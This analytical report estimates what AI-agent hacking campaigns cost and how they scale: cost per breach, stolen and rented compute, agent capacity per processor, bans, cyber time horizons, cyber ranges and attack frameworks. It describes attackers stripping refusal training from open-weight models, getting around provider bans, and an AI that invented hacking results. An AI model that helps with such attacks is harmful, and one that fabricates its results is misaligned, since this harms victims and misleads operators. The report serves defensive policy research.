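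| Model | Cap | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.36 | $0.39 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.42 | $0.48 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.26 | $0.34 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $0.81 | $1.06 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | $0.57 | $1.29 | 21 |

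The two cost columns divide each model's total bill by its attempts and by its successes. Kassianik and colleagues publish costs per solved challenge that are about three times higher, such as $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They seem to have divided the bill for all three attempts at each challenge by the number of challenges solved in one attempt. Claude Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58 must cover all 117 attempts, because 39 attempts capped at $2.10 each could have cost at most about $82. The models rank the same either way.

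DeepSeek V4 Flash shows the trade-off best. Raising its cap from $0.80 to $2.10 added ten percentage points to its success rate, but each extra success cost about $1.50, more than four times the average under the lower cap. An attacker with one chosen target would pay that. An attacker willing to take any target does better with the lower cap, because $1,000 buys about 2,900 successes there and 2,100 at the higher cap. This comparison assumes that there are always more targets to try and that every target has a flaw, as every Cybench challenge does.

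The table also shows that a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per successful break-in. GPT-5.5 costs more per token than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it needed about a seventh as many tool calls and cost less per success.

Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model's price is irrelevant to an attacker it refuses to help. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 at first, but solved 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Neither DeepSeek model refused any. CyberScoop adds that using cheaper models responsibly requires human management, an expense criminals can skip because they tend not to care about collateral damage.

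Kassianik and colleagues ran many of the same models on a defensive task, in which agents answered 31 questions about two intrusions by searching a public set of security logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points, well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls, compared with more than 4,000 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper concludes that extra spending helps attackers more than defenders, because defensive work depends on finding the right record and checking it.

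If that is right, cheaper tokens will favour attackers, but the evidence is mixed. When its spending cap rose from $0.80 to the full amount, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on the hacking challenges and only 2.6 on the defensive questions. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on hacking (2.6). Both models had probably also seen some of the defensive material in training, because each earned at least half the points on those questions without access to the logs.

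### Targets that may have no flaw

Each of these laboratory successes cost less than $10, and many cost less than $1. The Cairn operator's successes cost about $50 each, even though the agents appear to have used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model. The main reason is probably that an attacker in the field doesn't know which targets are weak, whereas every laboratory target has a weakness that an agent could find. The success rate against targets of opportunity is the share of targets with such a weakness, multiplied by the share of those targets where the agent finds it. If Cairn's agents found the weakness in 60% of the sites that had one, a 10% success rate would mean that about one site in six had one.

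Anthropic tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Given 20 contracts that real attackers had already exploited, Claude Opus 4.5 produced working exploits for 13, or 65%. The search for new flaws succeeded far less often. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports that GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently launched contracts for $3,476 and found two that it could exploit, a success rate of 0.07%. The $1.22 in the headline is the cost per attempt, and the cost per vulnerable contract found was $1,738. CryptoSlate regards $1,738 as an upper limit, because an attacker would first screen the contracts by their value, age and audit history.

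Attempts in the field also last longer. Cairn's successful ones took nearly 23 hours on average, and Báo Gia Lai reports that some tasks ran for more than five days. Part of that time may be waiting, which uses no tokens, but long attempts also build up long histories. Some attempts are aborted for reasons that laboratories can remove, such as a site going offline halfway through. In the field, the operator still pays for the tokens those attempts used, and NorForge's $5 includes them. Real websites also have no flag to show that an agent has finished. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without one, agents reported more false successes and exaggerated minor findings. The operator pays for the wasted steps and for someone to check the results.

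### What tokens cost

The average price per token depends on how much of an agent's reading is cached, so the cost of a standard job is a better guide than a price list. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated corporate networks with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices in July 2026, a full attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* These costs range from about 1.2 to 85 cents per million tokens. The app-signing campaign that Check Point found used about 36 billion tokens for $700 to $1,500, or 2 to 4 cents per million, so at least one real attacker paid close to the bottom of this range.

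The same model can look cheap or expensive depending on who sells it. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But Kassianik and colleagues found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most expensive per success of the four models in the table above. AISI used DeepSeek's own advertised prices, while Kassianik and colleagues used the average price of three outside providers, whose caching varied from run to run. This probably explains most of the difference, since caching changed the bill sevenfold in the invented attempt. AISI's real costs may also have been different, because it did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services.

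How fast prices are falling depends on whether the buyer wants a leading model or a fixed level of skill. For Anthropic's leading models, the price of a 100-million-token attempt did not fall between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the newer model was more capable. The price of a given level of skill fell sharply. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and cost $6.12 per task instead of $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 after five months at about a forty-fifth of the cost. These drops come from switching to a different company's model, and an attacker who already uses the cheapest adequate one can't repeat the saving, so it would be unreasonable to extrapolate a 45-fold fall every five months.

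Models are also using fewer tokens for the same work. In Anthropic's smart-contract study, the tokens used per successful exploit fell by more than 70% in six months, or by half about every three and a half months. If this continues and token prices stay flat, the cost of a given exploit will fall about elevenfold in a year. But this is a single six-month trend for an unusual kind of target, so a forecast to 2028 should not rely heavily on it.

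### Cheaper tokens, longer attempts

An operator can respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them. AISI found that raising an agent's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Ordinary businesses have already seen extra usage raise their costs. Báo Mới's *Nguy cơ tấn công mạng mới từ chi phí bảo mật* cites an example from the investor Elik Etzion, in which an automated workflow that should have cost 10 cents a run cost more than $1.50 because the system kept reprocessing and correcting its results.

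Whether attackers will do this depends partly on their other costs. Suppose 10 million tokens give a 5% chance of a break-in and 100 million give 10%. Each attempt also costs $5 in servers and the operator's time, whatever its length. The cost per breach is then:

| Price per million tokens | Short attempts (10 million tokens) | Long attempts (100 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | ($5 + $5) / 5% = $200 | ($50 + $5) / 10% = $550 |
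| $0.05 | ($0.50 + $5) / 5% = $110 | ($5 + $5) / 10% = $100 |

Short attempts are the better choice at the higher token price, but long attempts are better once tokens become ten times cheaper. The operator still spends $10 per attempt, half of it on tokens, but gets twice as many break-ins for the same money. Without the $5 fixed cost per attempt, short attempts would be better at both prices. Like high fixed costs, a shortage of targets would favor long attempts, because an operator running out of sites has a reason to try harder on each one.

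By Little's law, longer attempts mean more agents running at once, even if the operator starts attempts no faster than before. So if lower prices lead operators to run longer attempts, the number of concurrent agents could rise much faster than the number of victims.

### What the token bill leaves out

Wiz Research and Irregular leave out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any person involved. Kassianik and colleagues exclude servers, storage and analysts' time. A fuller formula is

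cost per breach = (tokens + servers + network access + human time, per attempt) / s + cost of turning one break-in into money

plus a share of one-off costs such as setting up the framework, which shrinks as the campaign grows.

Servers probably add little to the cost when the model runs on a seller's computers, because the operator's own machine only has to run the framework and can serve many agents. Network access may cost more, since targets block connections that behave suspiciously. Nobody has published either cost for a criminal campaign. Some operators pay less than the advertised price for tokens because they use stolen access to models.

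The operator's time can easily cost more than everything else. Suppose it is worth $30 an hour and each attempt takes ten minutes of it. That adds $5 to an attempt that otherwise costs $5, so at a 10% success rate the cost per breach rises from $50 to $100. If the operator looks only at successful attempts, the same ten minutes add $5 per breach, for a total of $55. Being able to ignore failures therefore saves far more than a modest cut in token prices would.

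Whether an attack is worth its cost also depends on what it earns. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, explains a simple model by Carlini and colleagues (2025), in which the value of an exploit is the profit from each use times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. The model suits a single flaw that works on many victims. When agents work on every target separately, a campaign is profitable only if the average break-in earns more than the full cost per breach. Even at $50 per breach that isn't guaranteed, because many break-ins are worth nothing to the attacker. The cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point found earned nothing, and only three of the app-signing operator's 300 or so certificates were usable.

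Smart contracts avoid most of this problem because a successful exploit yields money directly. The two new flaws in Anthropic's study would together have brought in $3,694, but only about $109 each in profit after paying for tokens. Four hours of the operator's time on each flaw, at $30 an hour, would have cost more than that.

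## How much computing power could attackers draw on?

An operator who buys tokens pays for time on someone else's processors, the specialised chips that run AI models. Estimates of how many agents attackers could run are based on four sources of processor time: paid commercial services, stolen accounts on those services, rented processors running an open-weight model, and processors the attacker owns. These sources differ in price, in who can cut the attacker off, and in how quickly they can do it.

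### Paid services and stolen accounts

A paid AI service is the simplest source of computing power for a small campaign, and often the cheapest. The Cairn campaign cost an estimated $10 or so an hour, probably for 15 to 50 simultaneous attempts. Leading AI companies have far more capacity than a campaign of that size needs. OpenAI, for example, launched tens of thousands of agents for a single evaluation. But a provider can see what the agents are doing and close the account, as Anthropic did during the Chinese-linked espionage campaign of 2025.

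Attackers with stolen accounts use the same services at the victim's expense, which Google calls LLMJacking. Its researchers found underground resellers offering leading models, and models altered to not refuse requests, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* adds that the adverts appeared on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces.

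It is unclear whether buyers pay the full rate for cached tokens, which make up most of what an agent reads. If they do, stolen access is not especially cheap even at the bottom of the range, 10 cents per million tokens. The app-signing operator that Check Point found paid less than half that, 2 to 4 cents per million. Stolen access therefore makes most sense for attackers who want a leading model or don't want an account of their own.

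Another reseller sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google believes only stolen keys could make that profitable. Someone supplying this reseller made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

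If each agent makes one call a minute, 500,000 calls in eight hours would come from about a thousand agents. A single stolen account can therefore support a very large campaign, but probably not for long. In a separate case, a botnet made millions of calls before the victim's credentials were revoked after about 24 hours. The reseller has also announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. A thousand agents that run for only one day in a month average 33 over that month.

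*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reached a similar view before these cases came to light. It says that the right stolen credentials could give an attacker a tremendous amount of computing power, but that the owner or provider could quickly take it away. Such theft tends to be noticed because cloud companies monitor for sudden jumps in usage.

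### Rented and owned processors

An attacker can also run an open-weight model on rented processors, and then the company that made the model has no account to close. In June 2025, *Inference economics of language models* used a price of $2 an hour for an H100, a data-centre processor that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. *InferenceBench* (2026) uses $1.99, so the price hardly changed. At $2 an hour, renting ten processors for 30 days costs $14,400, a hundred $144,000 and a thousand $1.44 million.

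The company renting out the processors can end the contract, though it usually sees much less of what the agents do than a model provider would. Renting many processors is also harder than the price suggests. Ee and colleagues point out that the big cloud companies limit how much each account can use and look for signs of fraud, and that long reservations are generally open only to vetted businesses that have passed credit and export-control checks. The smaller marketplace they describe claimed to have hundreds of H100s.

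Operators who rent processors also need enough of them to run the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and published tests mostly run it on servers with eight or more processors. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a server of eight B200s, which are newer than the H100. Eight processors at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour, more than the Cairn operator's estimated token bill. An operator running a large model for only a few dozen agents is usually better off buying tokens.

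Buying processors makes even less sense for most criminals. If a data-centre processor costs, say, $30,000, the same money would rent one for 15,000 hours at $2 an hour, or about 20 months of continuous use, and the buyer would also have to pay for electricity. Ee and colleagues rate owned processors as the hardest source of computing power to obtain but the easiest to keep, because only a seizure, a power cut or a broken machine can stop the owner from using them. Smaller models need much less hardware, and a single gaming card can run models about as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier.

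### How many agents fit on a processor

The usual formula for capacity is

concurrent agents = processors × tokens per second per processor / tokens per second per agent

Estimates of how many agents one processor can run can easily be too high by a factor of thirty or more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures AI hardware, reports in *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* that one B300 processor handles 71,955 tokens a second while each user receives 50 tokens a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,439 agents per processor. But the first figure appears to include every token the model reads, even cached ones, while the second covers only the tokens it writes. Agents read far more than they write. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of the same model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

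The processor's rate and the agent's rate have to count the same tokens. At 50 tokens a second, writing 413 tokens takes about eight seconds. An agent that made requests without pausing would process about 10,700 tokens a second, including input, so one processor could serve about seven such agents. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for software tools and makes one request a minute uses only about 1,470 tokens a second, so one processor can serve 49.

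| Processors (B300) | Agents that never pause | One request a minute | One request a minute, no reused input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 490 | 40 |
| 100 | 700 | 4,900 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 49,000 | 4,000 |

The last column is a worst case. Quilici and colleagues found that about 92% of input was reused from memory when an eight-processor B300 server handled 384 sessions at once. Without reuse, the processors would have to read about thirteen times as many tokens afresh, which would cut capacity thirteenfold if reading were their only work. In practice, the loss is often smaller. One set-up for another model, MiniMax M3, reused 29% of its input when 96% was possible, and at a similar load it had 60% of the throughput of a better set-up.

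The 384 sessions come to 48 per processor, which fits the formula if each session made about one request a minute. The sessions were replays of people using Claude Code, so they may include pauses that an agent working alone wouldn't take. The calculation also uses the median request length, and some requests were several times longer. For both reasons, 49 is more likely too high than too low.

Storing agents' histories for reuse takes up memory, and a server can run out of memory before it reaches the limit of its processing speed. The B300 server could hold about 43 million tokens of history in its processors' own memory, and a B200 server, tested with 196 sessions, could hold 22 million, or about 112,000 tokens per session in each case. If agents' histories were twice as long, roughly half as many agents would fit before the server had to move history to slower memory or read it again.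 Frameworks that summarise old material can therefore run more agents on the same hardware.

Less specialised users fit far fewer agents on a processor. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about ten agents on every four H200s, or 2.5 per processor, even though their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, is much smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *ThunderAgent* (2026), a server with eight older A100s and ordinary serving software began to slow down at 48 agents, or six per processor. A criminal who rents processors and uses standard software will probably get between these figures and the 49 in the table, depending mostly on the hardware. With one model, Quilici and colleagues measured twelve times better performance per dollar on a B300 than on an H100.

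A system can run more agents at once if each runs more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures how many coding agents a system can serve when each receives at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. An attacker who doesn't need quick responses could accept the slowest speed, but that would mostly increase the number of agents running at once rather than the number of attempts. Twice as many agents running at half the speed would finish about the same number of attempts a day.

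For this reason, tokens per day is a better measure of what attackers can do with their hardware. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured, one B300 processes 6.2 billion tokens a day. The app-signing campaign used 36 billion tokens in 15 days, about 39% of what one B300 could have processed in that time. The cryptocurrency campaign used 167.5 million tokens in four days, less than 1% of one B300's capacity over that period. These comparisons assume a model and a share of reused input similar to those in SemiAnalysis's measurement, and neither operator could have run DeepSeek V4 Pro on a single processor. Even so, the campaigns that investigators have measured needed little hardware.

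### What attackers can afford

In September 2026, Google called the cost of premium models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for attackers, Help Net Security reported. CrowdStrike concluded much the same about token budgets. Whether cost is a major barrier depends on the attacker's budget and choice of model.

The table below estimates how many agents each budget could run. It assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and serves 2.5 agents, and that a newer processor rents for about twice as much and serves 49. Each $2 of hourly spending therefore runs roughly 2.5 to 25 agents. The Cairn budget is NorForge's estimate, and the $100,000 budget is hypothetical. The two largest budgets are upper limits that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, set for a single operation, one for highly capable state-backed groups and the other for the most capable states.

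| Budget | Spending per hour | Agents running all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn, $5,000 over three weeks | $10 | 12 to 125 |
| Criminal group, $100,000 a month | $139 | 170 to 1,700 |
| State-backed group, $10 million a year | $1,142 | 1,400 to 14,000 |
| Leading state, $1 billion a year | $114,000 | 140,000 to 1.4 million |

The smallest budget would rent only five H100s, too few to run the largest models. That budget is still in the right range for the Cairn campaign, and money will probably limit how many agents an operator spending a few thousand dollars can run. But a criminal's budget can grow, because an operator whose break-ins earn more than they cost can spend the proceeds on more agents.

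A criminal group with $100,000 a month could run hundreds of agents on an open-weight model, and possibly more than a thousand. At this budget, I think computing power is no longer the main limit on opportunistic attacks. It still limits attackers who want agents that can carry out a long campaign against a well-defended network. Ee and colleagues estimate that the first model good enough for this would have 1 to 10 trillion parameters and need tens to hundreds of H100s. They think criminal syndicates could manage it if the minimum were nearer 50 to 200 H100s, which would cost $72,000 to $288,000 a month at $2 an hour each. If the model had 10 trillion parameters, they expect that only well-resourced groups, mostly state-backed, could run it at first.

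States can afford all of this, so computing power matters to them mainly when they want a leading model whose maker won't sell it to them.

### Would malicious agents stand out?

An attack campaign the size of Cairn would probably be too small to notice in the total demand for processors. It ran 15 to 50 concurrent attempts over three weeks, which comes to between 7,500 and 25,000 attempt-hours. Wang and colleagues used about 95,000 agent-hours for one academic study. Quilici and colleagues' benchmark, which measures how well hardware serves agents, keeps more than a thousand chips and about two megawatts of power in continuous use.

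Even 100,000 malicious agents running all the time, far more than current evidence supports, would need between 2,000 and 40,000 processors. The lower figure is about twice the size of the benchmark, and the higher one would fit in a single large AI data centre.

Malicious use is easiest to spot when attackers steal computing power through someone else's account, because the account's owner can see the jump in spending. A company that normally spends a few hundred dollars a day on AI will notice a bill of $100,000, and Google's investigators have seen charges above that in a single day. Malicious use is hardest to spot when a paying customer rents an ordinary number of processors.

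### Do bans cap the total?

Providers of leading models can limit the number of malicious agents by reading customers' requests and closing accounts. By Little's law, the average number of accounts an attacker has open equals the rate at which the attacker gains them times the average time each one lasts. An attacker who gains one account a day and runs ten agents on each would have an average of 100 agents running if the provider takes ten days to close an account, but only ten if it takes one day. Halving the time it takes to close accounts therefore halves the number of agents, unless attackers respond by gaining accounts faster.

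Banning attackers from a model only works if they can't get it or a substitute elsewhere. They can keep running an open-weight model whatever its maker does, and some already have substitutes. Google's analysts found that the Russian-language framework behind the first attack Google considers fully autonomous was connected to several leading models and to models running locally. If one provider had banned the operator, the agents could have continued using the other models.

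Attackers who lose access to leading models have to use weaker ones, because open-weight models are usually some months behind. Weaker models fail more often, but attackers can partly make up for this by running more agents. Wang and colleagues found that a team of ten agents using Qwen3.8-27B costs about as much as one or two agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At equal cost, the smaller model's teams beat the leading model on four of eight tasks. This result is probably too favourable to the weaker model, because every task had an automatic scorer that picked out the best attempt, which attackers rarely have on a real website. Still, it suggests banning attackers from leading models could increase the number of agents they run, even if it reduces the number of break-ins.

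Cloud companies can still shut down the processors that attackers rent to run open-weight models, but they have less evidence of misuse than model providers do. Ee and colleagues expect detection in these cases to depend on indirect signs, such as unusual purchases of computing power or suspicious payments. Attackers who own their processors avoid cloud companies' oversight too, and even ten modern processors could run between 70 and 490 agents by the calculation above.

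Bans therefore cap the number of agents running on the best models. This protects well-defended organisations, where an attack may succeed with a leading model but fail with a slightly older one. Bans do much less for a small online shop with an unpatched website. The Cairn campaign appears to have run on a DeepSeek model, so no ban by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would have stopped it.

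## How fast are the models and the tools improving?

Attackers who lose access to the leading models can still run weaker ones, so forecasting their attacks requires knowing how good the weaker models are and how quickly they are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it at a stated success rate. A cyber time horizon is measured on hacking tasks.

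### How researchers measure a time horizon

Researchers collect tasks of many lengths, time experts on them or estimate how long an expert would take, and run the model on each task. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR's method, which other groups have borrowed for hacking, fits a curve to that decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p(t) is the success rate on tasks that take an expert t hours, and β sets how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p(h) = 1/2. The 80% horizon is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h, so a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks.

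AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, using at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as exploiting a weakness in one self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

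The 16-minute figure measures how hard the tasks are for people. An agent may need much more or much less time. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily finish others that people find hard.

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, and on Lyptus's trend a doubling takes 5.7 months, so using five times the tokens lengthened the horizon about as much as ten months of progress would.

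### The estimates and why they moved

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, counting from late 2024 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, counting from 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, counting from 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
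| METR's results, counting from late 2024, as AISI calculated it | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last column converts each doubling time into yearly growth, and small differences in doubling time become large differences in growth. The earliest estimate comes from Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), which found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. Peters later listed weaknesses in that work, including that each model got a single try at each task. METR published its 3.6-month figure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

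Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around that time. Lyptus's two figures come from the same data, but the one that starts in 2019 shows much slower improvement because it includes five years of slower progress.

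New models also moved the estimates, because each trend is based on only a few models. When AISI left out each model in turn, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both did much better than either of AISI's trends implied, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

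It is hard to tell how fast the models are improving, partly because the tests became too easy. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When a model never fails, the tests can't show how long a task must be before it starts to fail, so its horizon could be far longer than the longest task. METR had the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR needed longer tasks because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less.

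The hacking estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close, at about five to six months per doubling, but they all predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. METR's estimate of 3.6 months is newer but covers mostly software work. Hacking and software skills have improved at similar rates, so growth in cyber horizons may well have sped up too, though the hacking data alone don't establish this.

### What models can do on simulated networks

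A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attacks. It tests whether an agent can combine, over many hours, the skills that short tasks test separately. AISI's first cyber range study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

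On the corporate network, GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. The best single run, which had a larger budget, reached step 22. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven.

Progress also rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

steps = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(tokens)

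Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps, b, but costs ten times as much as the last. The largest gain AISI measured from a tenfold increase was 59%. With that gain, Opus 4.6 would have gone from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 15.6 at 100 million, for about $85 a run. The next 5.8 steps would have needed a billion tokens and about $850. Attackers can get further by spending more, which AISI stresses takes no special skill, but waiting for a better model soon becomes the cheaper way to make progress.

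In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, which AISI calls The Last Ones. A later version completed that range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

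### What the ranges lack

None of these ranges had people defending it. On The Last Ones, agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had planted a route from start to finish. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines and no planted route, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company, including its small size and its lack of cloud services and real users. AISI had also made a configuration mistake that let the models start with more access than it intended. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them.

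The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation's lack of a security team may not matter much for targets of opportunity, because a small shop or dental practice rarely has one.

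For attacks on targets of opportunity, it matters more where a test begins. The Last Ones range starts after the attacker already has a foothold in the network, whereas these attacks succeed or fail at the break-in. The range is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do after a break-in than of how often it breaks in. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests both stages, with less impressive results. The models exploited real weaknesses in web software and made some progress through internal networks, but they missed less visible ways in, had trouble with long sequences of steps and triggered warnings when defences were active. Their results also varied a lot between runs, which matters less to an attacker with a thousand targets than to one with a single chosen target, because the average success rate is enough.

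### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best scores come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the better of the two leading open-weight models that AISI compared. It matched a leading model released four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, but on the ranges it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Lyptus estimates a lag of 5.7 months, which is within AISI's newer estimate.

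If horizons grow exponentially at a steady rate, a model that trails the leader by a fixed time has a horizon that is a fixed fraction of the leader's. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind has a horizon 36% to 55% as long as the leader's. The horizons of open-weight models therefore grow as fast as those of the leading models, as long as the lag stays constant.

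The lag also depends on the milestone. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the same range in one of ten attempts, which puts the lag at about three months by first completion. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, so it was further behind on reliability. AISI also cautions that its estimate of four to seven months may not hold for the jump that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

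For most attackers, when a skill reaches open-weight models matters more than when a leading model first shows it. The developer of a closed model can close attackers' accounts and train the model to refuse their requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its limits on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But users can run their own copies of an open-weight model and remove the training that makes it refuse. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests, and that Moonshot has since released the model's files.

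Some attackers use leading models, as the Chinese-linked espionage group of 2025 did, but the refusal figures suggest that this is getting harder. The lag is therefore a reasonable way to estimate when attackers in general will gain a skill, though a few will have it earlier. By this reasoning, most criminals cannot match GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy at the end of 2026. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to have that ability during 2027.

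### What frameworks changed

Even with a capable model, one person can't attack a thousand targets if they have to start each agent, read its results and tell it what to do next. The Cairn operator's agents tried more than 1,200 sites in three weeks. At ten minutes of attention per site, that would have taken 200 hours, or about 67 hours a week. At an hour per site, it would have taken ten people working full-time. Instead, the framework managed the agents from an instruction of fewer than 100 characters.

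Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the 2025 espionage campaign used mostly unsophisticated open-source tools, and that the new elements were the software that coordinated them and the volume of work it got through. The model also overstated its findings and invented results, so people had to check them. Such software can save an operator much less time if someone has to check everything the agents report.

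Frameworks spread differently from improvements in models because anyone can copy a framework for running many agents once it is published, and withdrawing it does little good, as happened with ARTEX. The ability to run many agents can therefore reach many attackers within weeks. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, two months after ARTEX came out, with organisations in several sectors reporting "agentic offensive frameworks". IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no abilities beyond those of ordinary attackers. The change was in the attacks' speed, persistence and cost. The timing fits frameworks as a cause, but several capable and cheap models also came out in 2026, so frameworks probably don't explain the whole rise.

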